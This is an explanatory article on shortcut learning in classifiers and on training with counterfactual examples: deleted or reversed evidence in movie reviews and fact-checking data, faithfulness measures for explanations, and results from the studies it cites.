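# Training classifiers on counterfactual examples so that they rely on the right evidence

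## What it means for a classifier to rely on the right evidence

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier can sort movie reviews into positive and negative, or chest X-rays into those with and without signs of pneumonia. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a training procedure sets their numerical parameters using labelled examples.

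A classifier can give the right label for the wrong reason. In a positive review, the words of praise are the evidence for the label, and when a person or a model marks them, they form a rationale. A classifier may instead rely on another feature common in positive reviews, such as discussion of love stories, and it will still score well as long as that correlation holds. Training on counterfactual examples is one proposed remedy. A counterfactual example is a copy of a training input, edited to show how it would look if one thing about it were different. In the version most relevant here, people or programs delete the evidence or reverse its meaning, change the label to match, and train the classifier on both the copies and the originals.

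### Shortcuts

Suppose a classifier learns to recognise cows from photographs. Most of the training photographs of cows also show grass, because that is where cows usually stand, so a classifier that detects grass will get most of them right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how networks that seem to classify cows well fail when the cow stands on a beach, and how a network can label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not justify it, and that stops predicting it when conditions change.

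Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by which tests they pass and fail. Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A rule that only memorises the training data fails this test. A shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass around them, passes it because the test photographs also show cows on grass. The shortcut fails on an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule passes both tests.

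In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use the shape, the position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than random guessing once position no longer matched the label.

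The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise hospitals, in part from a metal token that appears on the scans, and could guess the diagnosis fairly well from how common pneumonia was at each hospital. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) explains the mechanism with a similar example, a classifier that reads doctors' notes. The hospital affects both how often a condition occurs and how the notes look, including the boilerplate at the top. The hospital is therefore a confounder, a third factor that makes two things go together although neither causes the other. As a result, boilerplate predicts the diagnosis in notes from the training hospitals but not in notes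 from elsewhere.

### Why ordinary training cannot tell the two apart

Training usually means searching for the classifier f that makes the average loss on n labelled examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not take into account which part of the input produced the prediction. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other animal does, a classifier that detects cows and one that detects grass will make the same predictions and have the same loss. Adding more photographs of the same kind does not change this. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) identifies the procedure's core weakness as its use of every correlation in the pooled data, whether or not the correlation holds elsewhere.

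Real shortcuts are seldom perfect. A few cows in the training photographs stand on beaches, and relying on grass raises the loss on those, but training still tends to favour the shortcut. A common loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. An example's influence on the classifier's score during training is proportional to 1 − p, so it is fifty times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Once the classifier has used grass to reach 0.99 on the ordinary cow photographs, they do almost nothing to teach it what a cow looks like. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how the network then overfits to the few remaining exceptions, which lowers the loss without teaching it the general rule.

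*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so detecting it requires combining them. The third entry is a shortcut that alone agrees with the label in all but a small share of cases. Ordinary gradient training learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the growth of this learned feature then suppresses learning of the true rule. As the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third entry agrees with the label and to 0% on those where it doesn't, even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

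The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. High average accuracy doesn't show that a classifier has learned the true rule. If the shortcut misleads in 1% of cases, a classifier that uses only the shortcut still scores 99%. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which is zero for this classifier.

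### Counterfactuals that describe a model and counterfactuals that train one

The word "counterfactual" came into this field with two different uses. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their standard example, a bank's system refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would change a given model's prediction. Ideally it is the smallest such change, which Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world", though they add that several different changes may be more useful to the applicant than the closest one.

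A counterfactual explanation describes the model and need not describe reality. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman more because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" is true of him even if Capricorns are no more trustworthy than other people. Likewise, "without the grass, the prediction would not have been cow" can correctly explain the prediction of a classifier that relies on the wrong evidence.

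Counterfactual examples can also be used as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired people to rewrite movie reviews so that the opposite label applied, then trained classifiers on the originals and rewrites together. Such a training set is called counterfactually augmented data. Programs can also write the examples. *iFlip* (2026) presents a method for generating label-flipping versions of texts, and compares a classifier trained only on the original texts and labels with one also trained on an edited version of each text and its new label.

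A counterfactual explanation must change the model's prediction, even if a person would label the edited input the same way, whereas a counterfactual training example must change the correct label, regardless of what the model predicts. For example, replacing the grass with sand in a photograph of a cow may change a classifier's prediction, but the photograph still shows a cow. Training on that photograph with the label "not a cow" would teach the classifier to repeat its mistake.

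### Three kinds of edit

An editor can delete the evidence, replace it with evidence for the opposite label, or keep it and change another part of the text.

| Edit | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | This romance has a superb script. | Positive |
| Delete the evidence | This romance has a script. | Neither |
| Replace the evidence | This romance has a dreadful script. | Negative |
| Change something else | This thriller has a superb script. | Positive |

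Deletion and replacement are both label-reversing edits, in the sense that the original label no longer applies. The last row is a label-preserving edit.

Deletions, replacements and label-preserving edits place different demands on the classifier and on the people who prepare the data. When the evidence for "positive" is deleted, the classifier's confidence in that label should drop. Deletion is easy if someone has already marked the rationale, but it doesn't always settle what the classifier should predict instead. A photograph with its cow removed can be labeled "no cow", but a review with its opinion removed has no sentiment to label, so the classifier has to be trained to give something like equal probabilities. Replacement settles the new label but requires a writer who can produce a coherent text. After a label-preserving edit, the prediction should stay the same. In the notation of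 Feder and colleagues, X(z) is the note that a doctor would have written at hospital z about the same diagnosis, and a good classifier f gives the same output for X(z) at every z. To create such examples, someone has to know or guess that the hospital is the thing to vary.

Adding label-reversed copies of training examples can weaken a shortcut that no one has identified. Suppose a training set has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and 40 of the positive ones and 10 of the negative ones mention romance. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever a review mentions romance is correct for 80% of those 50 reviews. An editor then writes a label-reversed copy of every review, changing only the opinions and leaving the romance in. With the copies added, 50 positive and 50 negative reviews mention romance, so the same rule is correct for only half of them.

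| Reviews that mention romance | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Reversed copies | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Both together | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Editing the forty positive reviews that mention romance produces forty negative ones, and editing the ten negative reviews produces ten positive ones. The combined set of originals and edits has fifty of each, so a mention of romance carries no information about the label. In general, if *a* positive and *b* negative reviews contain some feature that the editor leaves untouched, the combined set has *a* + *b* of each. This holds even for features that nobody thought of. Words of praise still predict the label, because the editor changes them whenever the label changes. Edits that added or removed romance without changing the label would also make half the reviews that mention romance positive, but they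 would balance only that feature.

The middle row shows that the copies on their own contain the reverse shortcut, so training on them alone would teach a classifier to treat romance as a bad sign. Kaushik and colleagues saw something close to this, as words like "romantic" and "horror" ranked among the strongest features of simple classifiers trained on either half of their data. The cancellation also depends on how the editor changes the reviews. If the editor cuts the romance out of ten of the forty positive romances while turning them negative, the combined set has 50 positive and 40 negative reviews that mention romance, and the positive share rises from 50% to 56%. A stock phrase that editors add to every negative copy would become a new shortcut. And a classifier that can recognise edited text could learn that romance is good in an original and bad in a copy, because reviews that mention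 romance are still 80% positive among the originals and 20% positive among the copies.

Balanced data remove the reward for using a shortcut, but showing whether a given model ever used it, or has stopped, takes a separate test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran such a test on models trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is much more common in contradictions (odds ratio 2.86), but that doesn't show that a model relies on it. The researchers therefore removed such patterns from the text while keeping the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten suspicious patterns, the language model BERT relied on nine and its close relative RoBERTa on six, though both had trained on the same pairs.

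### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations are another way to learn what a model relies on. An explanation can be a sentence of prose, a rationale marked in the input, or a saliency map, which scores how much each pixel or word influenced the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility should be distinguished from faithfulness. A plausible explanation looks right to people, while a faithful one accurately describes what drove the model's prediction.

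An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates the explanation. Its output will sound like a person's reasons but need not reflect the computation that produced the label. Conversely, a saliency map that highlights the grass around a cow looks wrong, but if the classifier relied on the grass, the map is faithful and a developer needs to see it. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for example when a judge reads one next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

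They argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, since anyone who could judge that by eye would already understand the model. Even if an explanation helps users do better work, that is little evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, although the highlights would not show how the model reached them. They also expect no explanation to be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies what it explains, so they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

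In *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for rationales in text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two measures that are now standard. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted label on the full input x, and let r be the rationale.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the marked evidence is gone, so a high value is good. A negative value means that the model became more confident without its supposed reasons. Sufficiency is how much the model loses when it sees the marked evidence and nothing else, so a low value is good. (Conventions vary: *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) reports sufficiency on a scale where higher is better.)

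Suppose a classifier gives "The script is superb and the cast is wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two explanations of that prediction mark different words.

| Marked words | p without them | p on them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, wonderful | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| superb | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Comprehensiveness strongly favours the first explanation, and sufficiency slightly favours the second. Removing "superb" barely changes the prediction because "wonderful" still supports it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that neither is wrong when this happens. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and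 sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to support it. Highlighting words does not show which of the two is meant. The evidence in the second row is sufficient but not necessary, a combination that *Lost in Interpretation* treats as typical of neat summaries that do not reflect the model's actual cues.

DeYoung and colleagues found that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On one movie-review classifier they compared attention weights, which the network computes internally for each word, with LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Attention agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, on a scale where 1 is perfect), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, averaged over deletions of different sizes). LIME scored higher on both measures on a fact-checking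 task, so the trade-off is not fixed.

Both measures share a weakness. Cutting the key words out of a text makes it unusual, so the probability may fall because the input is strange and not because the evidence is missing. The problem is worse when the model was trained on the same deletions later used to score it.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also don't distinguish good evidence from bad. Suppose a classifier gives 0.80 to any review that contains the word "romance" and 0.50 to all others. An explanation that marks "romance" has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a perfect sufficiency of 0, so it is faithful to the classifier, even though the classifier relies on the wrong evidence.

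### Three questions for every method

A claim that training has made a classifier rely on the right evidence therefore needs three separate checks:

1. Does accuracy hold when the shortcut breaks? An out-of-distribution test or worst-group accuracy can answer this.
2. Does the prediction change when the evidence changes? This takes inputs with the evidence deleted or replaced.
3. Does the explanation report what drove the prediction? Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are partial answers.

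A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A classifier may recognize cows on beaches because it relies on ear tags instead of grass, and it will then still output "cow" if someone erases the animal and leaves the tag. Another may rely on both the animal and the grass, so that its confidence drops when the cow is erased, as it should, but also when the cow is on a beach. A saliency map can faithfully show that a classifier relies on grass, even though the classifier fails both tests. If a classifier passes both, the fluent written reasons that accompany its output may still come from a component that had no part in the decision.

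## Deleting the evidence from reviews and fact-checking texts

Deleting marked evidence from a text is easy, but it does not determine what a classifier should output for the remaining text. Researchers have tried lower confidence in the original label, a separate label for missing evidence, and the opposite label.

### Lower confidence by a fixed margin

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) describes an early version of the idea. Annotators highlighted the phrases in a movie review that indicated whether someone should see the film. For each highlighted phrase, a program made a contrast document, a copy of the review without that one phrase.

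The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero means positive. For review xᵢ with label yᵢ (+1 or −1), ordinary training requires

yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

Here w is the list of word weights, w · xᵢ is the review's score, and ξᵢ is the amount by which the review misses its target, which training penalises. Zaidan and colleagues added a requirement for each contrast document vᵢⱼ:

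yᵢ (w · xᵢ − w · vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ (1 − ξᵢⱼ)

The original must outscore the copy by at least a margin μ. If μ is 0.3 and a positive review scores 1.4, the copy with one phrase of praise removed should score at most 1.1, which is still clearly positive. This requirement is sensible because each copy lost only one marked phrase, and the reviews had between eight and nine on average.

Dividing by μ gives

yᵢ (w · (xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/μ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ

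This requirement has the same form as the ordinary one, so the vector (xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/μ can serve as another training example with label yᵢ, and standard software can train the classifier. Violations on these extra examples have their own penalty weight, since the marked phrases may be less reliable than the labels. Ordinary examples also include a constant 1, which lets the classifier favour one label overall. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so the extra examples have a 0 in its place.

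The division also makes it easier to see what the classifier learns. The features record only whether a word occurs, so subtracting the copy from the original leaves just the words of the deleted phrase that appear nowhere else in the review. Each extra example is in effect a short review containing only those words. One sample phrase in the annotators' guidelines was "the romance was enchanting". If only "romance" and "enchanting" are left after the subtraction, the requirement applies to the sum of their weights. Raising either weight satisfies it equally well, so marking a phrase doesn't separate the evidence from a shortcut inside the same phrase.

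Zaidan and colleagues used 2,000 reviews, half of them positive. One author marked phrases in 1,800 of them, and the other 200 were the test set. With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast documents raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. When only half of the training reviews had marked phrases, accuracy was still 91.7%.

In a separate comparison, ordinary classifiers lost accuracy when they were trained on reviews with all the marked phrases cut out, and lost even more when they were trained on the marked phrases alone. The phrases therefore held much of the useful evidence, but the rest of the text helped too. Some of the loss may come from training on fragments and testing on whole reviews.

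Three of four annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to mark phrases and choose a label as to choose a label alone. The fourth took 4.5 times as long. At double the time per review, annotating 800 reviews with marked phrases takes about as long as labeling 1,600 without them, and training on the 800 gave slightly better accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%).

None of this shows that the classifier relied less on shortcuts, since the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews. The margin requirement is also weak, because a classifier can give words of praise enough weight to satisfy it for every contrast document and still give more weight to the word "romance".

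In *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011) trained classifiers to identify which of 14 causes, such as fatigue or bad weather, contributed to an aviation incident described in a report. Besides contrast documents, they made the opposite, "residue" examples that each keep one marked phrase and drop everything else. The classifier must score the full report higher than the phrase alone by the same kind of margin. They reasoned that annotators never mark all the evidence, so the classifier should also learn from the unmarked text.

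They measured success by F-score, which combines precision (the share of predicted causes that are correct) with recall (the share of true causes that the classifier finds). Contrast documents raised the F-score only from 42.2 to 43.2, while residue examples raised it to 49.0. The gain from residue examples came entirely from recall, which doubled from 36.2% to 72.8%, while precision fell from 50.8% to 36.9%. This may be because, algebraically, subtracting the phrase from the report leaves the rest of the report as a positive example, so training raises the weights of all the other words, relevant or not. That may help when annotators miss a lot of the evidence, but it also teaches the classifier to use any shortcut in the unmarked text.

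### A third label for missing evidence

A fact-checking model receives a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. The third label is the natural one for an example whose evidence has been deleted. A model can label many claims correctly without reading the evidence, because some sound false and others state facts that the model learned in earlier training.

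Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, studied three Wikipedia-based fact-checking datasets. FEVER contains claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles, VitaminC pairs claims with successive versions of an edited sentence, and HoVer contains claims that require combining two to four sentences from different articles. HoVer has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", and the second covers both refuted and undecided claims.

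The program removes either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adjective or a subordinate clause. For example, the claim "North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978" comes with evidence that it was a state in Southeast Asia which existed from 1945 to 1976. Without the final clause, the evidence is still a normal English sentence, but it no longer shows whether the claim is true. Keeping the sentence normal reduces the risk that a model reacts to the text because it looks strange.

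Deletion doesn't guarantee that the remaining evidence is insufficient, because the deleted part may be irrelevant or repeated elsewhere. Atanasova and colleagues therefore trained three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative, ALBERT) and had people judge 3,000 shortened texts. When all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, people agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three classified it as sufficient, people found it insufficient in 430 of 1,000. The models were most accurate at detecting missing dates (63%) and least accurate at detecting missing adverbs (21%).

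Because agreement on "insufficient" was so reliable, it could replace human labelling in the training data. For each claim with a definite verdict, the procedure adds up to three kinds of example:

- The evidence with something deleted, if the two models not currently in training both judge it insufficient. The label becomes "not enough information", or "not supported" in HoVer.
- The full evidence plus a distractor, the sentence from the same article that shares the most words with the claim. The original label stays.
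- The distractor alone, labelled like the deleted versions. It discourages the model from treating shared words as support.

The filter excludes cases from the training set when all the models wrongly predict that the evidence is still sufficient, although a model has the most to learn from these cases.

The researchers used these examples in two ways. Augmentation simply adds them to the training data with their labels. The contrastive method uses no labels for them. It adds a loss on the internal vectors that the model computes, where e is the vector for the original, e⁺ for the version with the distractor added, and eₖ⁻ for each insufficient version:

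contrastive loss = −log σ(s(e, e⁺)) − Σₖ log σ(1 − s(e, eₖ⁻))

The function s measures how similar two vectors are (their cosine similarity minus a constant), and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The published formula omits the minus signs, but minimising the loss requires them. The loss falls as the original moves closer to the version that keeps its label and away from the insufficient ones. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the usual classification loss.

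The results for RoBERTa are typical. Scores are F-scores averaged over the labels.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Contrastive | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, shortened evidence | 59.1 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| HoVer, shortened evidence | 64.8 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| VitaminC, shortened evidence | 69.1 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| FEVER, original test | 88.7 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| HoVer, original test | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
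| VitaminC, original test | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.7 |

Across the three models and three collections, augmentation added 5.6 to 16.8 points on shortened evidence and 0.3 to 2.6 points on the original tests. The gains on shortened evidence are probably somewhat inflated, because the same program made the deletions for both training and testing.

Two other tests are more independent. In one, Atanasova and colleagues replaced the evidence with evidence for a different claim that shared many words with the original. Augmentation improved detection of this mismatch in eight of nine cases, by as much as 20 percentage points for RoBERTa on HoVer, but it made ALBERT worse on VitaminC (80.7% to 75.7%). In the other, they removed the evidence. Before the extra training, BERT still gave a verdict on 36% of the HoVer claims, so it must have been using the claim alone. Afterwards, it did so on less than 1%.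 This is direct evidence that the training weakened a shortcut, though a few cases remained. For example, RoBERTa still output "refutes" for the claim "The Times is a website" when given no evidence.

### Recognising insufficient evidence in 2025 and 2026

Larger language models store more facts, so they can rely more on those facts when the evidence is deleted. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a verdict and the sentences that justify it, delete those sentences, and ask again. The model may still judge that the text supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and cite an irrelevant sentence instead. They measure sensitivity as the share of the original accuracy lost after the first deletion, which would ideally be all of it. This tests the model's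 explanation as well as its verdict, since the deleted sentences are the ones the model cited.

Their training method, REAL, pairs each claim c and document S with a copy of the document without its evidence E:

loss = −log P(correct verdict, E | c, S) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | c, S without E)

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, on FEVER only.

| Model | FEVER accuracy | FEVER sensitivity | Climate-FEVER accuracy | Climate-FEVER sensitivity |
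|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.1 | 43.8 | 69.4 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 84.5 | 3.9 |
| REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 74.9 | 95.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less sensitive to its evidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Deng and colleagues left out all claims whose original label was "not enough information". The ordinary version was therefore never trained on that answer and was unlikely to give it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, REAL was almost as accurate on FEVER but nearly ten points less accurate on Climate-FEVER, which pairs climate claims with isolated sentences from several articles. On two collections of scientific and medical claims, the two methods were within about one point of each other.

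Here too, the shortened document sometimes still justified the original verdict, because FEVER's annotators had marked enough sentences to settle each claim but not every sentence that could. Training on such a document with the label "not enough information" penalises the classifier for a correct answer. Deng and colleagues had three other language models search for further evidence and deleted whatever most of them found. On Climate-FEVER, this raised the F-score for selecting the right evidence from 41.3 to 66.7.

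A model that passes such a test may still have learned only what deletion looks like. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained models on scientific claims and varied only how they made the examples of insufficient evidence. One version used a fixed placeholder stating that there was no evidence, another unrelated passages, and another passages that shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it. Models trained on placeholders scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on related but insufficient passages in all fifteen training runs, across three kinds of model.

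Training with unrelated passages gave a recall of 22% on 54 related passages that people had confirmed were insufficient. Training with related passages gave 69%, and training with a mixture of all five constructions gave 92%. Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, which recognised 96% of the 54 before fine-tuning, partly because it labelled passages insufficient too often. Fine-tuning on the mixture gave 86%, but fine-tuning on placeholders reduced recall to 1%, so fine-tuning can remove an ability that the model already had.

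Deleting one sentence from a document is closer to the harder constructions, since the remaining text is still on topic. But *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that deletion shortens the evidence, so a model could call it insufficient from its length alone. The data of Atanasova and colleagues have this flaw, because their insufficient versions are mostly shorter than the original and their distractor version is longer. Still, the improvement on evidence for other claims suggests that their models learned more than length. One remedy is to replace the deleted passage with an irrelevant one of similar length. Another is to delete something irrelevant and keep the label, as *DeFacto* (2025) does by hiding image regions irrelevant to the question.

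These results come from controlled tests, in which someone has already supplied the right documents. The problem was still far from solved in 2025 for real claims and evidence from the web. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second shared task on AVeriTeC, a collection of such claims, scored above 0.1 on the labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

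### Which label the remaining text should get

A lack of evidence for one answer is rarely evidence for the opposite answer. A positive review doesn't become negative when someone deletes its praise, and a claim doesn't become false when someone deletes the sentence supporting it.

Giving a text the opposite label after deleting its evidence can teach the classifier a new shortcut. In the earlier example, 50 reviews mention romance, of which 40 are positive and 10 are negative. If we delete every opinion and reverse every label, 40 of the edited copies are negative and 10 are positive. With no opinions left to use, the classifier can learn that romance means negative, which is right for 80% of the copies. If the target is instead equal probability for both labels, the classifier gains nothing by using romance.

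| Target after deletion | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | Some evidence remains, or there is no label for "undecided" | The classifier can comply and still rely mostly on a shortcut |
| A third label | Claims or questions that a text may leave open | The classifier may learn signs of deletion, such as length |
| The opposite label | The label itself means that something is present or proven | Any leftover evidence makes the new label wrong |

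Confusing "insufficient" with "refuted" causes errors. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that models systematically overuse "refutes" on AVeriTeC. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses a language model to check claims against evidence, and its prompt tells the model to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention it. Without this rule, the model treats such claims as false, which inflates the error count.

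Once the evidence is deleted, the opposite label is correct if the task is to detect whether something is present, such as a cow in a photograph. (With many possible classes there is no single opposite, but a loss function can penalize predicting the original class.) The aviation reports are similar. Pilots seldom mention causes that played no part, so usually the only sign that fatigue was not a cause is that nothing in the report suggests it. Abedin and colleagues still kept the original label on their contrast documents and trained the classifier only to be less confident in it. Each contrast document had a single phrase deleted, and the remaining phrases could still show that the cause was present.

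Sometimes the definition of the labels determines which one is correct after the evidence is deleted. In HoVer, "not supported" is correct for any claim whose support is gone, but the label doesn't distinguish false claims from undecided ones. Criminal law also has a default answer, because doubt must favour the accused. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from Chinese criminal cases in which the correct answer is "charge not established" whenever the text withholds decisive facts or contains only the accusation. The test also includes shortened cases that keep enough evidence for the charge, so a model can't succeed by giving that answer for every short text.

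For other questions about presence, the answer can be "no" only if the text covers every place the thing could appear. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of asking whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the full index of titles, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top twenty search results, or from an index of the main track only, the answer is unknown.

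They tested three fairly small models on pairs of such texts with the same question and the same listed facts. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" to 37% of the questions whose answer was unknown, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41%, and Gemma-4-12B to 76%. Stating the rule explicitly and having the models reason step by step reduced these rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. Even then, the models correctly answered "unknown" in just 7% to 22% of cases where only the type of source implied that a list was incomplete.

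## Rewriting movie reviews so that the label reverses

If an editor replaces a review's praise with criticism instead of only deleting it, the result is a negative review, and a classifier can train on it like any other example.

### How the editors worked

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 reviews from the film website IMDb, half of them positive, after excluding the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable. They hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review. The researchers checked every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65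 for it.

One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Two other editors kept the positive words but changed the context so that they no longer expressed praise. One changed the description of a fictional world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". The other put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?"

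The two editors of a review often changed different words. On average, both editors changed only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed, and only 16% in the longest reviews. A revision therefore shows one way to reverse a review's label and doesn't identify all the evidence for that label.

Training treats originals and revisions alike. With labels of +1 and −1, and x̃ᵢ as the revised version of xᵢ, it minimises

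average loss = (1/2n) × Σ [ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + ℓ( f(x̃ᵢ), −yᵢ ) ]

The loss doesn't use the information about which revision belongs to which original, although some other methods do, such as gradient supervision.

### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

The table gives accuracy for a linear support vector machine (SVM) and for BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revised | BERT, originals | BERT, revised |
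|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. BERT, which had been pretrained on a large amount of other text, lost only about five points. Doubling the number of originals barely helped the SVM on revised reviews, while adding the same number of revisions raised its accuracy to 87.3%. On original reviews, each classifier trained on the combined data scored less than two points lower than it did when trained on an equal amount of original data.

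The scores on revised reviews probably overstate the benefit, because the same pool of editors wrote the training and test revisions. Revised reviews also seem easier to classify. The SVM reached 91.2% when trained and tested on revised reviews, but only 80.0% with originals. One likely reason is that editors reused a small set of words. "Great", "best" and "amazing" were among their most common additions to negative reviews.

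The last row shows that a few revisions help even in a much larger training set, but they are too few to remove a shortcut. Suppose again that 80% of the original reviews that mention romance are positive. Adding one reversed copy for every eleven originals lowers that share only to about 75%. When the researchers added 1,700 revisions to 19,000 originals, the accuracy of Naive Bayes, another simple classifier that works from word counts, rose only from 42.8% to 48.4% on revised reviews.

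### Tests on other kinds of text

A better test uses text that neither the reviewers nor the editors wrote. Kaushik and colleagues tested the classifiers on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts, and Yelp reviews of local businesses. Film genres rarely matter in reviews of appliances or gift cards, but "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same there as in film reviews. Each cell gives accuracy after training on the combined data, followed by accuracy after training on 3,400 original reviews.

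| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 77.1 / 74.7 | 66.5 / 61.2 | 87.6 / 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.6 / 66.9 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 89.6 / 77.5 |
| Bi-LSTM | 82.7 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 86.2 / 78.0 |
| ELMo | 78.4 / 79.1 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 |
| BERT | 85.1 / 80.0 | 82.9 / 79.3 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

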